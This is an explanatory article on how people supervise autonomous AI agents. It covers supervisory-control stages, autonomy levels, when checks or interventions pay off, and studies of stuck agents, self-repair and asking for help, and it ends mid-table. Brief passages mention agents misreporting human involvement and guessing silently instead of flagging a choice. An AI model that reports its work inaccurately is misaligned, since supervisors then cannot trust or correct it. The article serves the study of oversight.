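# Human supervision of autonomous AI agents: stuck tasks, task decomposition and the limits of non-expert oversight

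## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. In most current agents, a large language model reads a text description of the situation and produces the next step, which ordinary software carries out. People give agents work that takes minutes or hours, such as repairing software, booking travel or compiling a report from dozens of web pages. A person, the agent's supervisor, is still responsible for the result and may plan the work, approve steps, answer the agent's questions, interrupt it, take over or review its output.

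Before language models existed, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described the job of supervising systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, which he called supervisory control. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine (turns the plan into instructions), monitors it, intervenes, and learns something for the next plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) used this scheme to study 19 experienced developers. They watched each developer use a coding agent for about 40 minutes on a task of their own, and had them draw their way of supervising as a diagram. The resulting scheme has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets, which means turning guidance that the developer keeps repeating into something reusable. Waiting is now a separate stage, and "intervene" has been replaced by separate stages for instructing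 the agent and fixing the work by hand. The sample is small, and everyone in it had at least three years' experience in software or a related research field, so the scheme describes people who could probably have done much of the work themselves.

### The loop

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, define an autonomous agent by a loop of perception, reasoning and action. For example, suppose a small firm asks a coding agent, in one sentence, to add refunds to its billing program. The agent's first action is to search the program's files for the code that records payments. The observation (whatever an action returns) is a list of files, which the model uses to choose its next action, opening the payments file. Each payment there has an amount, a date and a customer. The agent writes a function that records a refund as a negative payment, then runs the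 program's tests. Two fail because an older part of the program rejects negative amounts. The agent reads the error messages, changes the older part and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent reports that refunds work.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and a single job may chain dozens of actions. The supervisor can stop the cycle at any point; otherwise, the agent decides when it ends. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, in a session that starts from a person's prompt, the agent stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context, and it hands back something it "believes works".

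The tests in the refund example are useful, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. If a clerk clicks the refund button twice and the program pays the customer twice, no test fails. This is a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and passes the available checks.

The model works from a limited window of text. When a long job fills that window, Claude Code replaces older material with a summary that may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A supervisor who said at the start "leave the live customer database alone" can't assume the instruction still has any effect three hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

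### Where a supervisor can act

Before the work starts, the supervisor sets the goal, may agree a plan with the agent, and decides what the agent may do without asking. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the agent drafts a plan as a list of plain sentences, the user edits it, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can correct the plan in a few words. The user's request was clear, but the agent lacked a fact it needed. In the refund job, the missing fact might be that the firm never refunds delivery charges, a rule the owner knows but the code doesn't contain. Mozannar and colleagues expect that an early correction takes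 much less effort than a late one, though they present the benefits of joint planning as hypotheses.

Permission settings determine how often an agent stops for approval. Claude Code, a widely known coding agent, has a manual mode, in which it asks before editing a file or running a command, and a mode that allows file edits but still asks about most other commands. A third mode lets it only explore and propose changes. In a fourth, called auto, a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the person. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto, so software does most of the step-by-step approval by default, leaving the person to supervise the plan and the result.

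During the work, the supervisor can approve or refuse an action, answer a question, interrupt, take over, and hand the work back. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who uses Magentic-UI to book a shuttle to work. While the agent is filling in the form, the employee takes control of its browser and picks a different seat. Later the agent prompts the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking. The supervisor can also take over for steps the agent can't do, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. When handing the work back, the supervisor has to tell the agent what changed, or it will continue from an outdated view of the page.

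How much an interruption achieves depends on what the agent has already done. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind to the earlier version. The snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployed services. If the agent writes a bad refund function, the supervisor can restore the old file, but rewinding won't recover money the agent sent to a customer while trying the function out on the live payment service.

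After the agent finishes, the supervisor reviews the result and the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and observations. The supervisor then accepts the result, rejects it, or sends it back with a follow-up request. In the shuttle example, the employee checks the booking by going back through the agent's actions. A reviewer of the refund code who did the same would find the passing tests, the new function and the change to the older part of the program, but might miss the double refund, since people who review finished work miss many errors.

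### How the job changes with autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, and the descriptions below apply them to the refund job instead.

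| Level and role | The refund job | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and writes the feature; the agent suggests code and looks things up on request | All of it; the agent takes no action without the user's request or approval |
| 2. Collaborator | The two split a shared plan: the user writes the refund rules, the agent writes the database code | Editing the plan and the agent's work; taking over at any time |
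| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and builds, and asks which kinds of refund the firm allows | Pausing, commenting, requesting changes; often no direct takeover |
| 4. Approver | The agent builds alone and stops only for things like a missing password or a sign-off before release | Approving, refusing, supplying what is missing |
| 5. Observer | The agent builds and releases the feature; the user can read the log | An emergency off-switch |

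Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so agents don't automatically move up the table as they get better. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Claude Code's permission modes support this view, since a user can press a single keyboard shortcut to change how often the same agent has to ask. Capability still affects which settings are sensible, and Feng and colleagues accept that it can influence autonomy.

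The way the supervisor learns about the work does change down the table. An operator knows the refund code from having written it, while an approver sees it only when the agent stops, and the agent largely chooses when to stop. It may stop for a blocker, which is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that prevents it from doing the task correctly, or for an action that it classes as consequential. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential and how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping" once their attention has drifted. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) states the underlying difficulty for automation in general, which is that the more automated a process becomes, the less a supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it.

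Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most settings. They allow exceptions for test environments sealed off from the outside world and for work so complex that a user's involvement would add errors the agent would have avoided alone. The second exception matters for everything that follows because it rests on the idea that human involvement can make a result worse.

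Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much supervision an agent needs. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they let a user approve or refuse its actions, then give advice as well, and keep adding involvement until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The procedure is only a sketch, with no results yet, and placing one agent at level 1 could take five rounds. But it measures something more useful than the usual benchmark, which records only whether the agent succeeded alone.

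### What an intervention requires

An intervention is any action a supervisor takes that changes the course of an agent already at work. For it to help, the supervisor must notice a problem, understand it, know a better course, and have the power and time to act.

When the refund agent changes the older code that rejected negative amounts, the overseer has to notice and understand the change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split this into three parts: the information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The change is available in the trace, but it may be three lines among several hundred, so detection is uncertain. Interpretation takes knowledge of why the old rule existed. Perhaps it stopped clerks from typing a minus sign by accident and crediting customers who had paid nothing. An overseer who doesn't know this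 may think the agent is just fixing a failed test and miss that the change allows the mistake again. Knowing a better solution, such as storing refunds as a separate kind of record so that the old rule can stay, is a further step. A non-expert, meaning a person who lacks the knowledge to do the task, may have every line on the screen without detecting the change, let alone interpreting it correctly.

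Finally, a supervisor needs the power and time to act. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this power causal power, and their examples of its absence are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. They call knowledge of the risk and its remedy epistemic access. They also require self-control and fitting intentions. A dull enough job can take away self-control, because someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles on which nothing ever happens will not keep paying attention. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, but a reviewer whose employer counts closed tickets may mainly want to close tickets.

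Sterz and colleagues derive their conditions from the premise that oversight exists to mitigate risk, and they don't measure how often real overseers meet them. On that premise, oversight succeeds when it reduces risk. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a supervisor who reads every step and approves every request has achieved nothing until they find an error and correct it.

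### When a check is worth making

Supervision takes time, and a supervisor who checks everything may use up all the time the agent saved. A simple rule, meant as an illustration and not as an empirical finding, helps to decide. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains a serious error, *d* the chance that this particular reviewer finds and fixes it, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays when

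*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. Say the refund feature has a one-in-ten chance of a serious error (*p* = 0.1), that such an error would take ten hours to sort out after release (*L* = 600 minutes), and that a check takes ten minutes (*c* = 10). The developer who wrote the billing program would catch the error half the time, so her check saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 minutes on average and is worth doing. The office manager would catch it one time in ten, so his check takes 10 minutes to save an average of 6. To break even, a reviewer needs a one-in-six chance of catching the error (*d* = 1/6). The same task can therefore be worth checking for one person and not for another.

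At an error rate of 10%, the office manager cannot make up for this by looking longer, according to the model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026). The model treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time this reviewer needs to find an error that is there. If *R* is the time a repair takes, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above κ/(*L* − *R*). The developer has an even chance of finding an error in ten minutes, so her κ is about 14 minutes and, with Lijo's repair time of 10 minutes, her threshold is about 2.4%. At an error rate of 10%, she should check for about 20 minutes rather than ten. The office manager's κ is about 95 minutes and his threshold is about 16%, so no length of check is worthwhile for him at that error rate. The model assumes at most one serious error per piece of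 work and a steady search, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In practice the hard part is knowing *p*. A supervisor who believes that the agent errs once in a hundred jobs, when it errs once in ten, will calculate that the developer's check saves 3 minutes and will skip it. Experience corrects such a belief slowly. Lijo calculates that a supervisor would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.85%. The rule also leaves out the damage a reviewer does by changing work that was already correct.

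The loss *L* is often easier to judge, at least roughly, because it depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. If the agent is about to send real refunds to customers and a mistake would waste a hundred hours, even the office manager's ten-minute check saves an hour on average. He should skip the code review and insist on approving the payments.

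## When agents get stuck and people step in

A task is stuck when the agent stops making progress because it loops, stalls, or lacks knowledge or access it can't get alone. The cause determines what help the supervisor must provide and who is able to provide it. For example, anyone who has a password can enter it, but it takes someone who knows a billing program to see that the agent has misdiagnosed a bug in it.

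### Ways of getting stuck

An agent stuck in a loop is the easiest to spot. It repeats an action that has already failed or keeps collecting information it already has. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a shopping agent that keeps switching between two product pages, even though it has found that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement. The agent already has the information it needs, so the supervisor only has to tell it to choose the second product. In the real web tasks recorded for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), people broke loops by carrying out a few steps themselves.

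An agent working from a wrong assumption can appear to be making progress when it isn't. In one trace from Duan and colleagues, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. That error was visible on the screen, but a wrong diagnosis of a software fault often isn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 real coding sessions and describes agents that blamed stale cached data for a build failure when the fault lay in a specific file. In about 41% of such misdiagnoses, the agent had acted before gathering enough information about the project. The supervisor needs to know the field well enough to supply the right diagnosis, or at least a good reason to doubt the agent's.

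The context an agent lacks is often what the user wants. Guo and colleagues' participants asked an agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised that they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent heading for the wrong one. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a developer who wants numbered pages asks an agent to split a long list into pages, and the agent builds a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Correcting either mistake takes no special skill, since users are the best judges of what they want. But they may not realise they left something out until the agent has guessed, so even a careful plan at the start won't catch everything.

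Sometimes an agent has worked out what to do but can't proceed without a password, an access key or permission to use a database. Providing that access also authorizes the agent to use it, so the supervisor has to decide whether the agent should have it. An agent building the refund feature might ask for access to the live payment service when a test copy would do.

The last obstacle is an interface the agent can't operate. Guo and colleagues list dropdown menus, picture puzzles, page layouts that change and pages that fail to load properly. A person who takes over for such a step is mostly operating the interface for the agent.

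Of the five problems, a wrong diagnosis is therefore the one a non-expert is least likely to be able to fix. The others mostly require someone to take a fresh look, state a preference, give permission or make a few clicks. That may explain how people can usefully supervise agents that are better than they are at much of the work.

### Why people interrupt and why the agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the largest count of these causes. Anthropic sampled 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code and 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The most common reasons were these:

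| Why people interrupt | Share | Why Claude Code stops itself | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent is slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They have enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
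| They want to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In about half of the interruptions, the supervisor was rescuing an agent that was stuck or off course. In at least 19%, the person had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their mind. Counting interruptions therefore overstates how often the agent was failing. Of the agent's own stops, 46% were for information, clarification or access. Another 35% offered a choice between approaches, where the user may have had a preference or may have had no basis for choosing.

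Claude assigned these categories, and it could have counted a failure as "enough help" if it mistook a frustrated user for a satisfied one. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its privacy rules prevented it from reading the underlying conversations. Outsiders can't check how often such errors happened. Anthropic was also studying its own product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

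The study's best-known finding is that experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

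This is plausible, but Anthropic notes other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. At the time, the product also asked users to approve each action by default, which partly accounts for beginners' caution. The experienced users were also heavy users of the coding agent, who may have supervised it differently from the start. Anthropic published the figures in February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

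Even if experience does lead users to interrupt more, that doesn't show they supervise better. They can interrupt too late or correct something that was already right, and Anthropic didn't measure whether experienced users caught more errors. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People seem to give complex work less step-by-step attention, probably in part because it has so many steps.

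Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Claude again judged both difficulty and success. The agent seems to have needed less help, though staff also had four months to learn which jobs to give it and how to describe them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which Baumann and colleagues found surprisingly low compared with Anthropic's results. Anthropic had reported that Claude Code asks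 more often than people interrupt, especially on complex tasks, but the reverse was true in the public logs. The two studies had different users and classification methods, so the disagreement doesn't show that either count is wrong.

Baumann and colleagues also counted how people responded after a turn ended. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Most correction in these sessions therefore happened between turns. This makes sense because the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, and a user can wait for the result and then object. So the interruption rate, which gets most of the attention, measures only a small part of what supervisors do.

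### How people share a web task with an agent

Guo and colleagues studied supervision outside programming by asking 20 people aged 20 to 30 to each complete 20 web tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. Ten tasks were assigned, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for no more than $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action on the page before taking it, and the participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 tasks.

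Participants said they stepped in to correct errors and loops, to steer the agent towards preferences it had missed, and to help with web pages it couldn't handle. Some also took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly when repeating a task after an earlier failure. On the set tasks, people carried out 1.6 of 8.7 steps on average, though the human share works out about twice as high from the paper's overall totals.

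To compare participants, Guo and colleagues calculated four measures:

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of actions.
- Intensity is the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions.
- Position is how far through the task the human actions fall on average, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action.

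Suppose a task takes ten actions. The user takes over for actions 4 and 5, lets the agent continue, then takes over again for actions 9 and 10 to finish the task. There are two interventions in ten actions, so the frequency is 0.2. The user takes four actions and the agent takes six, so the intensity is 0.67. The average position is 0.7, and the handback rate is one half because the user returns control after one of the two interventions.

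A clustering program then sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users intervened selectively and fairly early, and consistently handed control back. The difference between the takeover and collaborative groups matters for design, because takeover users need a good summary of where the work stands, while collaborative users need an agent that can continue the task after a person has changed something.

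The styles describe this sample more than they describe established types of people. Guo and colleagues set the number of groups at four, and the method produces however many groups the researcher requests. The 20 participants average five to a group. The study also doesn't establish which style produces the best results.

Supervising the agent used up much of the time these users might have saved. On the set tasks, the agent's steps took an average of 93 seconds and the person's took 24, but the person also had to watch the agent. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7, which is about neutral.

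An agent that could predict when its user would want to step in could pause only at those points and leave the user free the rest of the time. Guo and colleagues trained two models to predict, before each agent action, whether the person would intervene. They report accuracy improvements of 61.4% to 63.4%, but these are percentage-point gains over the same models before training, which were right on only 24% and 18% of steps. The better of the two trained models was right on 85.3% of steps. Interventions are rare, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" gets the same score.

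The model is still more useful than that program, which never finds an intervention. People had intervened at about 37 of the 251 steps in the test. Judging by its scores, the trained model found eight of these and raised eight false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, found more than half of the interventions, but nearly four in five of its alarms were false. A supervisor who relied on either model would miss many of the moments when people in the study chose to act, or face many needless questions.

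Guo and colleagues nevertheless built their predictor into the browser agent and tried it with 16 people, four from the original group and 12 newcomers. Average ratings were 36.8% higher than for the earlier version, and ratings of whether the agent saved time also rose. But the old and new ratings came from mostly different people, who weren't randomly assigned to a version. The result gives some reason to think people like fewer pauses, but it doesn't show that they caught the errors that mattered.

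### Help on longer tasks

The web tasks took a minute or two. Longer work gives an agent more chances to get stuck. The clearest figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use its coding agents. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

Those hours estimate how long a person would need to do the task. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, a report for Fortune magazine, instead described the tasks as taking the agents four to eight hours. The two measures are easy to confuse because OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. Its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. But the two can differ widely. Anthropic cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests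 AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The supervisor of a "six-hour" task may therefore have to decide something long before six hours have passed.

The OpenAI figure also covers only successful tasks. It gives the share in which someone intervened, but not how often an intervention turned a failing task into a successful one. Some interventions may have been changes of plan, like the 5% of Claude Code interruptions in which the user changed the requirements. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, and need more of it as tasks become more complex. That seems fair, though a one-line answer and a complete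 change of approach both count as an intervention.

More of OpenAI's researchers are also running four or more agents at once. When one of those agents gets stuck, the person supervising it is often thinking about another task and must work out what happened before they can help.

### Waiting or stepping in

A supervisor who notices an agent's error can step in or leave it alone. The agent may fix the error itself, and interrupting takes time and may disrupt work that is otherwise going well. To study this choice, Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset, which contains 1,259 traces of agents working in web browsers, documents, spreadsheets and other desktop programs. Two AI models marked the errors in each trace, and a panel of three researchers checked every label. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) themselves.

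A repair here means that the agent removed the error or the obstacle it caused, whether or not it then completed the task. In 553 cases, the agent explicitly recognised the error or visibly began correcting it. In the other 172, the problem disappeared as the agent kept working. For example, the shopping agent might stop switching pages and buy the right product.

The repairs were usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents generally noticed an error within about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied more, so an agent that writes "I clicked the wrong field" may still need help.

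These figures give a rough estimate of how long it is worth waiting for an agent to repair its own error. Out of 100 errors on the desktop tasks, agents eventually repair about 55, including at least 27 within two steps. That leaves at most 73 errors open, and the agents later repair no more than 27 of them. The chance of a repair therefore drops from 55% to 38% or less after two steps without one. On the web tasks, it falls from 33% to about 20% after three steps. These estimates assume that the repairs whose timing Duan and colleagues could measure are typical of the rest.

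The models differed in how many errors they made and how many they repaired:

| Model and tasks | Traces | Errors | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

GPT-5 worked on different tasks with different software around it, so its low figure isn't evidence that it recovers worse than the others. The comparison between the two Claude models is fairer. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the older 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. All four models are old by the standards of October 2026. If the improvement between Claude models has continued, current agents repair more of their own errors, and these figures understate the case for waiting. The remaining errors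 may also be harder, which would make each necessary intervention more demanding.

Repairing errors was associated with success only when agents repaired all of them. Agents finished 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every marked error, 18.0% of those on which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. One unrepaired error can block a task, however many others the agent fixes. Easy tasks probably explain part of the pattern, since both repair and success are more likely on them. Agents still failed 40% of the tasks on which they repaired every marked error, so supervisors can't assume that an agent that has recovered from its errors will finish the task.

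Agents that had repaired one error went on to repair 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the first repair. It could equally be that some types of error are easy to repair every time, in which case the agent needn't have learned anything. Under either explanation, an agent that has just recovered from typing in the wrong field probably doesn't need a supervisor's help if it makes the same mistake again.

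Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, that could help supervisors decide which errors to leave alone. It uses the goal and up to five steps ending at the error to predict whether the agent will repair it. Its predictions were right about 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the model that ran the agent. It identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair, 64% of those that Sonnet 4.5 failed to repair and 59% of those that Kimi K2.5 failed to repair. About three in ten of the errors it flagged for help were ones that the agent went on to repair. In the test, the researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error, which a supervisor in real work would have to find first. They also didn't carry out any interventions, so the study doesn't show whether stepping in at the predicted moments would have improved the results.

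Stepping in can make them worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examined interventions in agents' work and found that they consistently lowered performance where agents usually succeeded, in some cases disastrously. Where agents usually failed, interventions brought modest gains. The paper explains this with a simple condition. Let *q* be the chance that the work fails if nobody intervenes, *r* the share of failing cases that an intervention rescues, and *s* the share of otherwise successful cases that it spoils. Intervening gains *q* × *r* and loses (1 − *q*) × *s*, so it helps on average when

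*q* > *s* / (*r* + *s*).

The condition was developed for automatic interventions, but it also applies to people, and the right moment to step in depends on who is supervising. Suppose an agent has made an error in a spreadsheet. The chance that it won't repair the error, *q*, is about 45% in the desktop tasks. A colleague who knows the spreadsheet well would rescue, say, 30% of the failing cases and spoil 10% of the others. Her threshold for stepping in is a *q* of 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so she should do it at once if she has the time. A newcomer who rescues 10% and spoils 15% has a threshold of 60%, so he should wait. After two steps without a repair, *q* has risen to at least 62%, and stepping in becomes just worthwhile even for him. The rescue and spoiling rates here are invented, and the paper recommends measuring them in a small trial before deploying any intervention.

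Tang and colleagues provide limited evidence against waiting for an agent to correct itself, because they counted only breakdowns that a developer had complained about. Their data leave out errors that the agent repaired before anyone objected. The logs showed how a breakdown was resolved in only about 9% of episodes. In those cases, the agent had corrected itself 3% of the time and needed the developer's pushback 91% of the time. ReInBench counts errors whether or not anyone objected, so it gives a better idea of what happens when a supervisor says nothing.

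The coding sessions help show which errors are worth giving an agent time to fix. The self-corrected share rose to about 20% for faulty commands, wrong file paths and similar slips, which usually produce an error message. An agent that builds an endlessly scrolling list for a developer who wanted numbered pages gets no such message, because the list works and the tests may pass. Only the developer can see that anything is wrong, so she gains little by waiting and should speak up straight away.

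Waiting is also safe only if the next few steps are harmless. The agent that typed "SEA" into the address bar lost a few steps and could start again. But if an agent enters the wrong amount in a payment form and its next action is to press "send", a supervisor who waits two steps will be too late to stop the payment.

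## When agents ask for help and when they guess

A supervisor who is in a meeting or running three other agents may not be watching when an agent goes wrong, so they depend on it to notice that it lacks something and ask. Claude Code seldom asked for clarification in the public coding logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, but that isn't necessarily a fault, because many gaps aren't worth asking about.

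An agent that finds a gap can first search its files or the web. If that fails, it has to guess or ask. As with the decision to check finished work, the choice depends on *L*, the loss if an error stands. Let *g* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong and *c* the cost of a question, including the interruption and any time the agent sits idle. Asking someone who knows the answer pays when

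*g* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent building the refund feature can't tell from the code whether the firm refunds delivery charges. Its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess would take 90 minutes to fix, and the owner would need 5 minutes to answer a question. Guessing would waste 27 minutes on average, which is more than the 5 minutes needed for an answer, so the agent should ask. The agent may also have to label a button "Refund" or "Return payment", with a 40% chance of picking the one the owner doesn't want. But changing a label takes two minutes, so guessing would waste less than a minute on average and the agent should choose without asking.

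The person the agent asks may not know the answer either, or may not be able to judge how it will affect the program. If the office manager would be wrong about delivery charges 20% of the time, his answer saves 9 minutes on average instead of 27. If he would be wrong 30% of the time, asking him is no better than letting the agent guess.

Like a supervisor deciding whether to check, the agent can misjudge the chance of error. In the delivery example, it should ask whenever *g* is above 5/90, or about 6%. An agent that puts its chance of error at 3% when it is really 30% will guess, without reporting that it had a choice. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which the agent keeps updating an estimate of its own chance of success, based on signs of uncertainty in its output. It hands the task to a stronger model, not a person, when that has the higher expected value.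 The evidence comes mainly from simulations. The paper proves that the method works only as well as the estimates are calibrated, and leaves open whether current models' signals are good enough.

### How HiL-Bench tests for gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use the term selective escalation for the skill of asking a person when, and only when, the agent can't close a gap itself. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, and published their benchmark in April 2026. It has 300 tasks. Half involve changing real software projects, and half involve writing a query that gets an answer out of a database. The team took tasks that leading models could already do, and annotators then removed or confused three to five facts in each one. This produced 1,131 blockers of three kinds:

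- Missing information (42%). A query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick a stop must be.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A query has to cover "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies with who is asking.
- Contradictory information (22%). A request for figures on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

Each missing fact in HiL-Bench had to be something the agent couldn't look up or guess. Annotators rejected any that a programmer might fill in correctly from habit, such as retrying a failed connection three times. The team also checked that models passed each task no more than 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when it had all the facts. Guessing is therefore almost always the wrong choice in the benchmark. This makes scoring straightforward, but the results don't show how often agents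 need to ask questions in ordinary work.

Agents discover most of the gaps only during the work. The phrase "quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds no cut-off for "quick". Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. Its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could inspect the databases. A supervisor who invites questions before the agent has opened any files will therefore miss most of the important questions.

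The agent asks for help by calling a tool named ask_human. A language model, Llama 3.3, stands in for the human and compares the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions also get that reply, and a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions that Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

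A real colleague would be more forgiving than the simulated human. If an agent asked her whether there was anything unusual about how the team counts pit stops, she would probably mention the cut-off. But she might also misremember it or not reply until the next morning, whereas the simulated human always answers correctly and at once.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions in two ways. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of the blockers that it asks about. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays close to the lower number:

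Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the paper's example, an agent identifies four of five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 44%. If the agent had found the same four blockers with four questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 89%.

### The fall in performance

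Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded. The table compares their results when they had every fact from the start with their results when they had to ask:

| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
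| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
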